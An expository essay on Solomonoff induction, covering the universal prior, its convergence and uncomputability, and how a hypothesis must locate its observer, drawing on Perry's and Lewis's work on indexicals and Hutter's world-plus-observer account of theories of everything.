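# Solomonoff induction and what it means to explain one's own observations

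## How Solomonoff induction weighs hypotheses

Solomonoff induction predicts how a string of symbols will continue by giving a probability for each possible next symbol. Its hypotheses are computer programs, in principle every program that could print such a string. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of its length, and it drops out once its output disagrees with the data. The forecast is a weighted average over the remaining programs. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical study of program length as a measure of information, published the method in 1964. It interests philosophers of science because it gives an exact form to the old questions of how past observations bear on future ones and why a simple theory deserves more trust than a complicated one that fits the same facts.

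The data string is an observation stream, the record of what one observer or instrument registers over time. A physical theory instead describes a whole world, with laws and starting conditions, and that world could be observed from many places. A program based on a physical theory therefore needs an extra part that specifies where in the world the observations occur and how they are turned into symbols. Writers on the subject disagree about what this part is and who should supply it, and much of the disagreement is about how many bits it takes.

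### Programs in place of theories

Occam's razor, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the observations. Epicurus, around 300 BC, held instead that one should keep every theory consistent with the observations. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) present Solomonoff's method as a way to combine these principles, in which every consistent hypothesis keeps some weight and simpler ones get more. Neither principle alone is quantitative. The razor does not define simplicity or specify how much worse a fit one should accept for a simpler theory.

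Solomonoff began by replacing theories with programs. A program is a finite string of bits that can be run on a Turing machine, the idealised computer with unlimited memory that Alan Turing described in 1936. Some Turing machines, called universal, can imitate any other if their input includes a description of it. We choose one universal machine, U, and write every hypothesis as a program for it, so that each hypothesis has a length in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output it. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand nines in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the nines, while a program for the random digits has to contain all thousand of them.

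For the weights 2^-L to serve as probabilities, their sum must not exceed 1. If every string of bits counted as a program, the 2^L strings of each length L would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. The programs are therefore restricted to a prefix-free set, in which no program is the beginning of another. For example, the set 0, 10, 110, 111 is prefix-free, and its weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The weights in a prefix-free set never sum to more than 1, a result called Kraft's inequality. To see why, suppose each bit of the machine's input is chosen by tossing a fair coin. The chance that the input begins with a particular program of L bits is 2^-L. No input can begin with two different programs, because one of them would then be the beginning of the other, so these chances add up to at most 1.

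The probability that a string x receives before any data is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output starts with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all programs p for which U prints x first.

This M is the universal prior. The programs in the sum need not stop after printing x, and most of the interesting ones keep printing. To prevent double counting, *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) includes a program only if deleting its last bit would leave a program that no longer prints x. This condition also makes the programs for any given x prefix-free. The coin-tossing picture still applies, and *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) uses it to define M(x) as the probability that U prints something beginning with x when its input is a sequence of fair coin tosses.

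Rathmanner and Hutter see in this picture a justification of Occam's razor. If all inputs of some large length N are equally likely, each has probability 2^-N. If U needs only the first L bits of an input to print x, the other N − L bits are padding, which can be filled in 2^(N−L) ways. The padded versions together have probability 2^(N−L) × 2^-N, which is 2^-L. Short programs get more probability because more inputs begin with them, even though nobody has put in a preference for short programs. This is at least a surprising route to Occam's razor, though it depends heavily on the starting assumption that all inputs to this particular machine are equally likely.

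Prediction is then ordinary conditional probability. After the string x, the forecast that the next bit is b is

M(xb) / M(x).

The numerator includes the programs that print x and then b, and the denominator includes all programs that print x. Programs keep their relative weights as long as they agree with the data. Some programs print x and then compute forever without printing anything more, so the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to slightly less than 1. Solomonoff rescales them to add up to 1.

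Solomonoff induction can represent hypotheses about chance even though each program is deterministic. A short program can instruct the machine to copy the rest of its input to the output, and if that input comes from coin tosses, the output behaves like tosses of a fair coin. Any particular run of twenty outcomes then takes the short program plus twenty more bits. More generally, one can write M as a mixture of probability distributions, including every computable one, with each distribution ν weighted by 2^-K(ν), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity. Rathmanner and Hutter report that this mixture and the sum over programs agree up to a constant factor.

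### Twenty alternating bits

Suppose the data are 20 alternating bits, starting 0101, and for simplicity that there are only three candidate programs. "Alternate" prints 01 forever and is 12 bits long. "Alternate, then zeros" does the same up to position 100 and then prints only zeros. Specifying the position and the change takes 7 more bits, for a total of 19. "Fair coin" is 8 bits long. These lengths are made up, but their order is reasonable.

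Both alternating programs give the data probability 1, so they keep their starting weights of 2^-12 and 2^-19. The coin starts with the largest weight, 2^-8, but it gives any particular run of 20 bits a probability of 2^-20, so its weight falls to 2^-28. Dividing each weight by the sum of the three gives "alternate" about 99.2% of the total. The table shows each program's share as the data come in.

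| Bits seen | "Fair coin" | "Alternate" | "Alternate, then zeros" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 5.9% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 97.7% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 0.0015% | 99.2% | 0.8% |

The coin hypothesis has more weight than "alternate" for the first three bits, equal weight after the fourth, and less from the fifth on. This is sensible, because 010 is too short to be good evidence of a law. The coin starts with a 4-bit advantage because its program is 4 bits shorter. It loses one bit of that advantage with each symbol, since "alternate" predicts the symbol with certainty and the coin gives it a probability of one half. Each hypothesis can be scored by adding its length in bits to the bits of improbability it gives to the data, with lower totals being better. After 20 symbols, the totals are 12 + 0 for "alternate", 19 + 0 for "alternate, then zeros", and 8 + 20 for the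 coin. One bit of length counts as much as one bit of improbability, which settles how to weigh simplicity against fit, something Occam's razor leaves open.

The 28 bits for the coin can also be read as the length of a program with the data stored inside it, because a program that copies its input, followed by the twenty bits 0101...01, is the same thing. So the explanations "it was chance" and "it just happens to be this list" take the same number of bits, and a rule gets more weight than either as soon as it is shorter than the list.

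The data up to place 100 cannot separate the two alternating programs. The ratio of their weights stays at 2^7, or 128 to 1, because of their lengths alone. Both also print a 0 at place 101, and they first differ at place 102. There "alternate" predicts a 1, which the forecast gives a probability of 128/129. If a 0 arrives instead, "alternate" is eliminated and the 19-bit program takes nearly all the weight. The method had kept this odd hypothesis, as Epicurus advised, so it was available when the data called for it. There is such a program for every possible switching place, but each needs bits to specify its place, so their combined weight is limited.

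With the full universal prior, infinitely many other programs join these three. The arithmetic for any pair of them stays the same.

### How good the forecasts are

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the forecasts get very good if the source of the data is computable. Let the bits come from a source that fixes the probability of each next bit by some computable rule μ, which may be a strict rule such as alternation or a chance rule such as a coin with a one-third bias. Let K be the length of the shortest program for μ. At every place in the stream, take the difference between the forecast probability of a 1 and its true probability under μ, and square it. The expected total of these squared errors, over the whole unending stream, is at most

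K × ln 2 / 2,

which is about 0.35 times K. Solomonoff states the result for the rescaled forecasts, and he treats the complexity term as approximate, so a machine-dependent constant comes along with it. (Rathmanner and Hutter give K × ln 2, without the half, because they add up the errors for both symbols.)

The proof uses the fact that the mixture M contains μ as one of its terms, with a weight of about 2^-K. All the other terms are at least zero, so M(x) is at least 2^-K × μ(x) for every string x. In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) expresses this in terms of log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the symbol that came next. The log losses along a stream add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole string. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor that knew μ from the start by at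 most K bits, however long the stream. For two probabilities of a binary event, twice the squared difference never exceeds the expected difference in log loss, measured in natural units. K bits equal K × ln 2 natural units, and halving this gives the bound.

For "alternate", with K at 12 bits, the bound is about 4.2. Every forecast that gives the true next symbol a probability below 1/2 adds more than 0.25 to the total. Leaving the constant aside, the method, which assumes only that the source is computable, can therefore make at most 16 such forecasts in the infinite stream.

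That exception is a real assumption. Rathmanner and Hutter think that computable sources cover essentially any environment scientists encounter, while Sterkenburg finds the claim that nature is computable hard to evaluate. The theorem also limits only the total error, not when the errors occur, and a source may behave simply for a very long time before it becomes complicated. Solomonoff gives the example of a system that answers algebra questions until its errors are tiny and then gets questions on linguistics. Its errors rise again, which is consistent with the theorem because a source that covers both subjects has a much larger K. Usually nobody knows K, so nobody can be sure at any given moment that the errors are over.

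Convergence also holds only with probability 1 under μ, which is weaker than convergence on every sequence that looks typical of μ. *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* addresses the stronger requirement, using Per Martin-Löf's precise definition of a typical sequence. It constructs a different predictor that meets this requirement but is not universal.

The theorem is about forecasts of symbols and guarantees nothing about how programs work internally, which is its most important limit for a theory of observers. No data can distinguish two programs that print the same stream forever, just as the first 101 symbols cannot distinguish the two alternating programs. If one program simulates a universe and reads the symbols off from it, while the other produces the same symbols in some other way, only their lengths determine which gets more weight.

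Sterkenburg doubts that even the preference for short programs is needed. The forecasts converge because the mixture gives every computable source some positive weight, and the proof holds whether or not the weights depend on program length. He also proves that feeding the universal machines with a biased coin instead of a fair one, so that a program's probability no longer depends on its length alone, yields exactly the same class of universal priors. His argument seems right as an objection to the claim that the mathematics justifies Occam's razor. The razor may still be a good rule for choosing among hypotheses, but anyone who uses it that way has to defend it on grounds other than the convergence theorem.

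### Uncomputability and Putnam's diagonal argument

Solomonoff made modest claims in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). In the abstract, he presents several models of prediction, says that one may not be equivalent to the others, and acknowledges that the paper has "few rigorous results". His work on induction also led to the idea of measuring an object's complexity by the length of its shortest program, which the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* describes as a side product. Andrey Kolmogorov, after whom the measure is named, arrived at it independently in 1965, and Gregory Chaitin did so soon after. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin gave the universal prior a firm mathematical basis in 1970 and 1971, and the convergence theorem followed in 1978.

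No computer can calculate M. An exact value of M(x) would require knowing, for every program, whether its output will ever begin with x, and no general procedure can determine this. A program that has printed nothing for a million steps may print x in the next few. One can only approach M(x) from below, by running all programs in parallel, a few steps of each in turn, and adding 2^-length for each program that prints x, where length is the program's length. The total rises towards M(x), but one never knows how much is still missing. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, call M's incomputability the main drawback of the approach.

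A cleverer method, as reliable as M and computable as well, is impossible. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who published it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg builds his account of Solomonoff induction around it. He starts from two requirements that one might reasonably place on a universal predictor:

- its forecasts should converge to the truth on every computable sequence;
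- it should itself be computable.

If a predictor met both, anyone could use it to construct a sequence that it fails to predict. At each place, they would compute the predictor's forecast given the symbols so far, then write down the symbol with the lower probability, or either one in a tie. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor gives each symbol in it a probability of at most one half. The predictor therefore never converges on this sequence, which contradicts the assumption that it meets both.

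Sterkenburg reads the Solomonoff–Levin construction as an attempt to avoid this argument by a method well known in the theory of computation. Suppose there were a computable list of all the computable functions that always return an answer. One could then define a new function whose value at n is the n-th function's value at n, plus 1. The new function would be computable and always return an answer, but it would differ from every function on the list, so no such list can exist. If functions that sometimes run for ever without an answer are also admitted, a computable list does exist. The argument no longer rules it out, because the n-th function may have no value at n to add 1 to. Levin's framework widens the class of probability distributions in the same way. It admits distributions whose probabilities sum to less than 1, as M's do because some programs stall, and it requires only that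 a computation can approach their values from below. This wider class has a universal member, M, which gives every other member a positive weight and still belongs to the class.

A computation can approach the probabilities of whole strings from below, but Sterkenburg shows that none can do the same for forecasts. A forecast is a ratio, M(xb)/M(x), and raising the estimates of both terms may raise or lower the ratio. If a computation could approach forecasts from below, we could use it to build a sequence by writing 1s until it shows that the forecast for another 1 exceeds one half, then writing a 0, and repeating this forever. Each run of 1s must eventually end, because M's forecasts would converge if the 1s continued forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but it contains infinitely many places where the forecast favoured a 1 and a 0 came. This contradicts the convergence theorem,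 which implies that M converges on every computable sequence.

Allowing a still wider class of predictors does not help, because versions of the same two arguments apply at every higher level of uncomputability. Sterkenburg concludes that no prediction method is universal, and that every method one can actually run makes restrictive assumptions about its data.

Defenders reply that M is a gold standard, which practical methods approximate better as they get more computing time. Sterkenburg answers that a computable approximation loses M's one distinctive merit, its reliability on all computable sequences. He adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M under some choice of universal machine and time limit, so the advice to approximate M rules out none of them. The gold standard does therefore seem to give little guidance to people who build learning systems. Philosophers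 who ask what an ideal reasoner should believe about its own observations need less from the method, mainly the rule that, of two programs for the same stream, one that is n bits longer has 2^-n times the weight. That rule holds whether or not anyone can compute the whole sum.

### Three senses of "subjective"

Rathmanner and Hutter call the prior "completely objective", but Sterkenburg reports that many people see the method's subjectivity as a main challenge to it. "Subjectivity" can refer to at least three separate things here, and people often mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

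M takes a single observer's stream of observations, and only what appears in that stream can count as evidence. When a physicist relies on a colleague's measurement, the evidence in the physicist's stream is the experience of reading the colleague's paper. Two people who update on different streams may still both end up giving most of their weight to programs that contain the same physics.

The hypothesis must include the observer. A program that runs the complete physics of the universe does not by itself print anyone's observation stream, and a program that fails to print the stream gets no weight. A hypothesis with physics in it therefore consists of a world program, which runs the physics, and an observer program, which picks out this stream from everything else that happens in that universe. This would be true even if the stream were a public record, such as the log of a telescope shared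 by a thousand astronomers, because the program would still have to locate the telescope.

The length of a hypothesis depends on the choice of universal machine U. Any two universal machines can imitate each other, so the complexities they assign to an object differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the object, but the theory does not limit the size of that constant. Solomonoff treated this freedom of choice as an advantage. He proposed that researchers build their prior knowledge into the machine by giving short definitions to the concepts they expect to need. If "planet" or "retina" has a short name on the machine, hypotheses about planets or retinas become shorter and start with more weight.

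## Why "my observations come from this sensor" is hard to state

Suppose someone's data are the log of a particular thermometer. A program that only simulates the universe gets no weight as a hypothesis about these data, because the log appears somewhere in its output rather than at the start.

This is easy to miss because, in ordinary speech, a theory explains the log if the universe it describes contains the thermometer. But a very simple theory can meet that standard. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) describes the endless string made by writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another. A very short program prints this string, and it contains every finite string, including a coded history of our universe. But specifying where that history occurs takes about as many bits as writing it out. Hutter compares the string to a perfect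 map, which is no use to people who do not know where they are on it.

The observer program that follows the world program has two parts. The locating part specifies a place in the universe, such as the position of the thermometer. The readout part turns the physical state at that place into symbols. For a digital thermometer, the readout must specify which voltages on which wire count as a 1, how often to sample them, and in what order to print the results. A mistake in either part rules the program out. For example, a program with the right physics and the right place, but a readout that swaps 0s and 1s, gets the first symbol wrong.

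The readout is harder to specify for a person. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks how the method is supposed to work for us, since it takes strings of symbols and our perceptions consist of "qualia", the felt qualities of experience. Hutter substitutes a video camera for the human observer, and suggests that the signals in the optic and other sensory nerves could replace the camera's data. This seems workable, but one could also take the signals at the retina or the visual cortex, and each choice gives a different stream and a readout part of a different length.

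Still, the readout part describes a physical process, so knowing more about cameras and nerves would help us write it. The locating part has to specify which sensor "this sensor" refers to without using the word "this", and philosophers have long found that word hard to replace.

### Perry's shopper and Lewis's two gods

Words such as "this", "I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, meaning that what they refer to depends on the speaker, the time and the place (John Perry, *Indexicals and Demonstratives*, 1997). One might regard them as abbreviations that are useful in conversation but could be replaced by names and descriptions in a full account of what someone believes.

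Perry argues against this in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) with a story about himself. He once followed a trail of sugar round and round a tall supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell them about the mess. The trail got thicker with each lap. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper he was chasing, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

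He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. His new belief, "I am making a mess", explains why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I". A longer description has the same problem. If he was thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, he still had to believe "I am that philosopher". He could also have been wrong about the beard and the store and still been right that he was making a mess.

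A belief can also be about the right person without the believer realising that he is that person. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter, where he sees his own reflection but doesn't recognise it. He points and says, truly, "he is making a mess", and then pushes his cart faster. In another of his examples, two lost campers disagree about where they are, even though they trust the same guidebook and would mark the same sentences in it as true, so no sentence in the guidebook expresses their disagreement.

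In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, published the same year, David Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who live in the same world and know exactly which world it is. Lewis takes a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, so learning a proposition narrows down which world one lives in. The gods therefore know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is.

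If this is possible, the gods must lack something other than knowledge of a proposition, because they have no propositions left to learn. In Lewis's account, a god who found out which god he is would correctly ascribe to himself a property that the other god lacks, such as living on the tallest mountain. Lewis treats all belief this way. For example, to believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does.

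The example depends on a large "if", since a god would presumably notice whether manna or a thunderbolt was leaving his own hand. Lewis suggests that the gods may see every part of their world equally well and so be unable to tell where they are seeing it from. Ordinary observers have more to go on, as another of Perry's characters shows. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads his own biography and a detailed account of the building. However much he reads, he does not know who or where he is. But he can also see his surroundings, and Lewis points out that the books may eventually convince him that exactly one person has such a view, Rudolf Lingens in aisle five on floor six. Solomonoff induction finds its observer in much the same way, by comparing a description of the world with a stream of observations.

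Perry separates what someone believes from the state of believing it. Everyone ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state and will look into their own cart, though each holds the belief about a different person. Perry does not conclude that there are private facts that only one person can grasp. Some philosophers deny that indexicals are essential. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry restates what he meant in 1979 and maintains that some indexicals are essential in that sense. The observer program raises only one narrow point from this dispute, on which Perry and Lewis agree, that a reader can accept a complete description of the world and still not know which part of it they are.

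### One sensor among 1,024

A toy case shows how Solomonoff induction handles the problem. Let a world program of 500 bits generate a universe with 1,024 sensors, numbered from 0 to 1,023. All the sensors work alike, so one readout part of 40 bits serves for any of them. The locating part is the sensor's number. Since 1,024 is 2^10, the number takes 10 bits, and sensor 613 is 1001100101. The whole program for sensor 613 is 500 + 40 + 10 = 550 bits long and has a weight of 2^-550. (The case is generous to the locating part, because it assumes that the world program already keeps a numbered list of sensors. Physics supplies no such list, so a realistic program would need further bits to define what a sensor is.)

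There are 1,024 such programs, all with the same weight. The program for sensor 613 contains the number 613 but nothing that means "mine", and the other programs differ only in the sensor number. Only comparing a program's output with an observer's data connects the program to that observer. If the sensors' readings are like independent coin tosses, each new symbol eliminates about half of the remaining wrong programs. After 10 symbols, an average of about one of the 1,023 wrong programs remains. After 20, the chance that any remain is about one in a thousand.

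A second reasoner, whose data come from sensor 20, starts with the same 1,024 programs but is left with a different one. The two reasoners resemble Perry's campers. They accept the same world program, which corresponds to the guidebook, and differ only in the ten-bit locating part.

The surviving program also has to compete with programs that contain no universe. The simplest of these copies out a stored list of the observations. In the earlier example, the program that copies its input took 8 bits, so a list program for n symbols takes 8 + n bits. After 100 symbols, it is 108 bits long, while the world program and its observer program total 550 bits, so the list program has far more weight. The list program is longer from the 543rd symbol on, and after 1,000 symbols it is longer by 458 bits.

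These figures assume that the physics fixes every reading. If chance events leave a fifth of a bit per symbol unpredicted, the world program's total becomes 550 + 0.2n bits, which is first shorter than the list at 678 symbols. A program with no universe in it can also do better than a list. If the readings follow a daily cycle, for example, such a program might use the cycle to describe them in 100 bits plus half a bit per symbol. The fully predictive 550-bit program is shorter than that only after 900 symbols.

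However long a record is, it favours a world program only if it contains regularities that simulating a universe captures in fewer bits than any shortcut does. If a sensor in the same universe is stuck at 0, its owner never has a reason to prefer the world program, because "print zeros forever" is always shorter.

### Two sensors with the same past

Now suppose that sensors 613 and 614 have had identical readings so far, and that at the next step 613 will read 1 and 614 will read 0. The programs for both agree with all the data, and both weigh 2^-550. On these two alone, the forecast that the next symbol is a 1 is

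2^-550 / (2^-550 + 2^-550) = 1/2.

The world program is deterministic and fixes both readings in advance, so the one half does not reflect any chance in the physics. It comes entirely from the equal lengths of the two locating parts. A numbering scheme that used 9 bits for sensor 613 and 11 for sensor 614 would make the forecast 80/20 without changing anything in the universe. (The two programs together weigh 2^-549, so a history that occurs twice gets twice the weight.)

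A reasoner who now observes a 1 discards the program for sensor 614. The reasoner has learned something, but not about what the universe contains, because all the weight was already on one world program. One of Lewis's gods would learn the same kind of thing by finding out which god he was. Before the new symbol arrived, reasoners at sensors 613 and 614 would have been in the same belief state, in Perry's sense, though each would have meant a different sensor by "this sensor".

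If the two sensors' readings never differ, both programs keep equal weight forever and make the same forecasts. If the gods see everything equally well, their observation streams may also be the same, and the method would leave them as ignorant as they are in Lewis's example. The method can represent the question "which one am I?" only to the extent that the answer affects some future symbol. This is reasonable for a method of prediction, but it will disappoint anyone who thinks the gods are missing something even when no observation depends on it.

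It is also debatable whether anyone could check the prediction of one half. An outsider who repeated the experiment would see one sensor read 1 and the other read 0 every time, whatever odds the reasoners had given. *Realism about the external world* (2026), a published debate, includes a defence of a view called Algorithmic Idealism that relies on such cases. According to this defence, physics textbooks offer no guidance on what a person should expect here, because different people cannot jointly test the answer, but the question still makes sense. The recommended procedure is to choose an algorithmic prior well beforehand, update it on what one learns, and use it in ordinary and exotic situations alike. The forecast of one half follows this procedure, but it depends on the numbering scheme, which gives opponents a reason to doubt that the procedure uncovers a chance that already existed.

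Situations similar to duplicated sensors arise constantly in Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which reality branches and essentially every physically possible outcome occurs in some branch. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) calls beliefs about one's place within a world "self-locating", and credits the idea to Lewis and Perry. It notes that uncertainty of this kind was extremely rare in pre-quantum physics. In a branching universe, such uncertainty would probably extend to almost all our beliefs except those about fundamental physics. Everettians generally take the probability of an outcome from the weight that quantum theory gives its branch. A locating part that numbered the branches with equally long numbers would therefore usually give different odds.

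### Why coordinates cannot replace "here"

The number 613 is a global address, which picks out the same sensor for everyone who uses it. Some critics of physicalism argue that the word "here" cannot be shorthand for such an address, such as a latitude and longitude. Physicalism is the view that a complete physical description of the world leaves no fact out.

Latitude and longitude may not identify a place uniquely in a very large universe, because there may be a twin Earth with a place at the same coordinates. One could add the planet's position in its galaxy, then the galaxy's position, and so on. The length of the address grows with the logarithm of the number of places it covers, so each doubling adds a bit. In the toy universe, a second planet with another 1,024 sensors would raise the index from 10 bits to 11, and about a million such planets would raise it to 30. People can use the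 word "here" without extending their addresses this far or knowing how far they would need to go, so its use cannot depend on an address that is unique in the whole universe.

Computers, for example, use 127.0.0.1 as a standard address for "this computer". A message sent to it reaches the machine that sent it, even without an internet connection. Every machine can therefore use the same address to refer to itself. A computer could in principle reach its own files through a globally unique address over the public network, but that route would be needlessly long.

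This is a convincing account of how people use "here", and it fits Perry's shopper, who could have known the exact coordinates of the torn sack and still kept walking. But it doesn't show that the observer program can use a local address. The address 127.0.0.1 works because the computer that looks it up is part of the network. The universal machine is not part of the universe it simulates, so an instruction to read the sensor "here" would not pick out any location in that universe. The locating part of the program has to identify the sensor from outside, by an index, by coordinates or by a description that fits only one sensor, and the length of this part depends on how many candidates there are. The reasoner receives its own data directly, so it needs no address for them.

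### Writing the observer program and owning its output

Writing the observer program is a separate problem from explaining what makes its output someone's observations. Writing it is a technical problem that requires deciding which physical events count as readings and how to specify them briefly. The data can expose mistakes in these decisions, and people who disagree about them may assign different numbers of bits to the same hypothesis.

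Even if the 550-bit program were complete and correct, it would not settle whether the log it prints is the reasoner's own. A reasoner whose data come from sensor 613 would treat the program as a hypothesis about its own observations, while a scientist studying the same universe from outside would treat the same program as a way to print one log out of 1,024. Adding a label that means "this is the reasoner's sensor" would not help, because one could attach the same label to each of the other 1,023 programs, and the reasoner would still have to find out which label was true. Perry's descriptions of himself failed for the same reason.

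Lewis (1983), in *Individuation by acquaintance and by stipulation*, finds a similar difficulty in the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's work. Hintikka identified individuals across possibilities by their relation to a subject, for example as the person the subject is looking at. That requires identifying the subject first, and Lewis argues that neither acquaintance nor description can do it. He solves this by treating the possibilities as possible individuals situated in worlds, instead of whole worlds. A world program paired with an observer program has almost this form, since it specifies a universe and one place in it where observations occur.

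For Lewis, the believer then ascribes one of these possibilities to himself or herself. The nearest step in Solomonoff induction is comparing a program's output with the data, which takes for granted whose data these are. A physicalist can reply that a wire determines whose data they are, because it runs from sensor 613 to a computer that compares its programs' output with the data it receives. An opponent can answer that the wire and the computer are also part of the world program's output, and that a reasoner who reads about them there still has to recognise that computer as itself.

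## The view that a full theory describes both the world and the observer

For Hutter, the observer program is part of the theory. A theory of everything without one is unfinished, and it may predict nothing at all. Hutter therefore writes a complete theory as a pair of programs, (q, s). The first, q, makes the universal machine print a string u that encodes the whole history of a universe, like the data file of an extremely detailed film that starts at the big bang. The second, s, reads u and prints an observation stream o:

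U(q) = u, and U(s, u) = o.

In the terms used so far, q is the world program and s is the observer program. Everything about the observer's position, orientation and powers of perception goes into s.

His rule for choosing between theories has two steps. First discard every pair whose output differs from the past observations in even one bit. Then, of the pairs that remain, choose the one with the smallest

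Length(q) + Length(s),

and let it run on to get a forecast. For sensor 613 in the toy universe, q is 500 bits long and s is 50.

The first term is familiar because physicists have long preferred simple laws. Hutter added the second and has continued to defend it. The abstract of his talk *Observer Localization in Multiverse Theories* (2018) describes locating the observer as both necessary and sufficient to keep a theory of everything from becoming a theory of nothing.

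### Theories that contain everything

If only q counted, the string of binary numbers described earlier would absurdly rank above every theory in physics as a theory of everything, because a very short program prints it. So would the binary digits of the square root of 2, which probably also contain a coded history of our universe, as an endless run of coin tosses does.

Hutter's rule excludes such strings because s has to include the observer's address, which adds back all the bits that q saved. For example, 1101 is thirteen in binary, so it appears as the thirteenth entry in the string of binary numbers, but writing "thirteen" in binary takes the same four digits. Some strings also appear earlier by luck, as 1101 does at the start. But there are far fewer short addresses than long strings, so most long strings have no address much shorter than themselves. The theory with the shortest q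 therefore has the longest total length when q and s are counted together, as this rule requires.

His formal rule seems to allow a shorter address than that. Since s can be any program, it could contain an ordinary physical theory, use it to calculate the history of the universe, and then find that history in the string. The pair would be only a constant number of bits longer than the physical theory with its own observer program. The string would still fail as a theory, because all the predictions would come from the physics inside s.

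Something similar happens with a more serious proposal. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a multiverse that consists of every computable universe. To print it with one program, Hutter imagines a table with a row for each possible program, containing the universe which that program generates. Printing the rows in order would never get past the first endless one, so the multiverse program works through the table along its diagonals and reaches every bit of every universe eventually. An observer in the universe generated by q then needs an observer program with three pieces:

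- a fixed routine, r, that recovers one row from the interleaved string;
- q itself, which says which row to recover;
- s, which extracts the observations from that universe as before.

The total is Length(q) + Length(s) plus a constant for r and the multiverse program. The multiverse of all computable universes is therefore almost as good as whatever theory physicists arrive at, but only because it uses their theory to specify which universe is ours.

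The same accounting applies to proposals that physicists discuss more often. The physicist Lee Smolin suggested that black holes produce new universes with different properties. This explains why a universe like ours exists somewhere, but it predicts little until someone specifies which universe we live in. String theory has almost no free parameters, but it seems to allow many ways of curling up the extra dimensions of space, and we have to specify which one gives our physics. Hutter guesses that this specification makes string theory about as long as the standard model of particle physics plus gravity, which has about 20 measured constants.

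### What an address costs

Hutter guesses that a naive program for the standard model plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), and that the shortest such program might be a tenth of that. He calls these rule-of-thumb figures and notes that the axioms of the combined theory are probably inconsistent as they stand.

To locate a person, he first sorts the stars by the date they formed, which the world program supplies. There are about 10^22 stars now and perhaps three times as many have ever existed, so an index for the Sun takes log2(3 × 10^22), or about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more bits, and one person among 7 billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, less than a thousandth of the length of the naive physics program and under one per cent of the length of the shorter one. This figure leaves out random noise and the observer's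 powers of perception, and it is open to dispute whether even the address could be this short.

A penalty of 111 bits divides a hypothesis's starting weight by about 2.6 × 10^33. The penalty applies only once, though, while better predictions save bits with every new observation. If a theory of a vast universe predicts each observation one bit better than its rival, it makes up the 111 bits after 111 observations. Hutter takes this to justify theories that put us at a random place in a huge universe.

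This view also applies to the familiar story of how science displaced us from the centre of the world. A small child places itself at the centre, at coordinates (0, 0, 0), and so doesn't need to specify where it is. It later learns that it is one person among billions. Astronomy similarly moved the Earth, the Sun and the galaxy out of the centre in turn. Each move left an unanswered question, such as why we live on this planet and not another. Hutter's scheme doesn't answer that question, but it counts the information needed to specify our location, which is 3 bits for the planet.

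### Two models of the sky

The move from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred sky shows the rule at work on a real choice. Take as data all the astronomical tables available in 1600. The geocentric model describes the sky more or less as people on Earth see it, so its observer program is simple. The heliocentric model gives positions around the Sun, so its observer program has to convert them into directions seen from a moving Earth. If both models fit the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one wins only if

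Length(q_G) − Length(q_H) > Length(s_H) − Length(s_G),

where G stands for geocentric and H for heliocentric. In words, the simpler sky has to save more bits than the change of coordinates costs.

Neither model was perfect, so each also needs a list of corrections, and the less accurate model needs a longer one. The lengths in this table are invented to show how the sum works.

| Part of the description | Geocentric | Heliocentric |
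|---|---|---|
| World program, q | 3,000 bits | 1,800 bits |
| Observer program, s | 200 bits | 500 bits |
| Corrections | 2,000 bits | 600 bits |
| Total | 5,200 bits | 2,900 bits |

Here the heliocentric model's q is 1,200 bits shorter and its s is 300 bits longer, so it would be preferable even if it were no more accurate. This matters because Copernicus's version did not at first predict better than the geocentric model. In Hutter's view its advantage was simplicity, and Kepler's later refinements outperformed every geocentric model. If q had been only 200 bits shorter, an astronomer who found the two models equally accurate should have kept the geocentric one.

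The rule scores a model on one observer's stream, so the heliocentric model gets no credit just for working equally well for an observer on Mars, though one might argue that it should. But Hutter's stream contains everything the observer has experienced, including school lessons, books and the results of experiments. Once it includes pictures from a spacecraft near Mars, the geocentric model needs extra bits to describe those as well.

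### Gaps, errors and chance

No existing theory reproduces anyone's complete observations, so as it stands the rule would discard them all. Hutter extends it by adding a table, b, of the bits that a theory gets wrong or leaves open, and minimising

Length(q) + Length(b) + Length(s).

A theory of the planets makes no predictions about passing cars. If none of the theories being compared predicts cars, their tables all contain the same entries for cars, and we can ignore those entries. Approximate theories fit the same scheme. Einstein's theory of gravity correctly predicts more binary digits of a planet's position than Newton's does, so its table is shorter.

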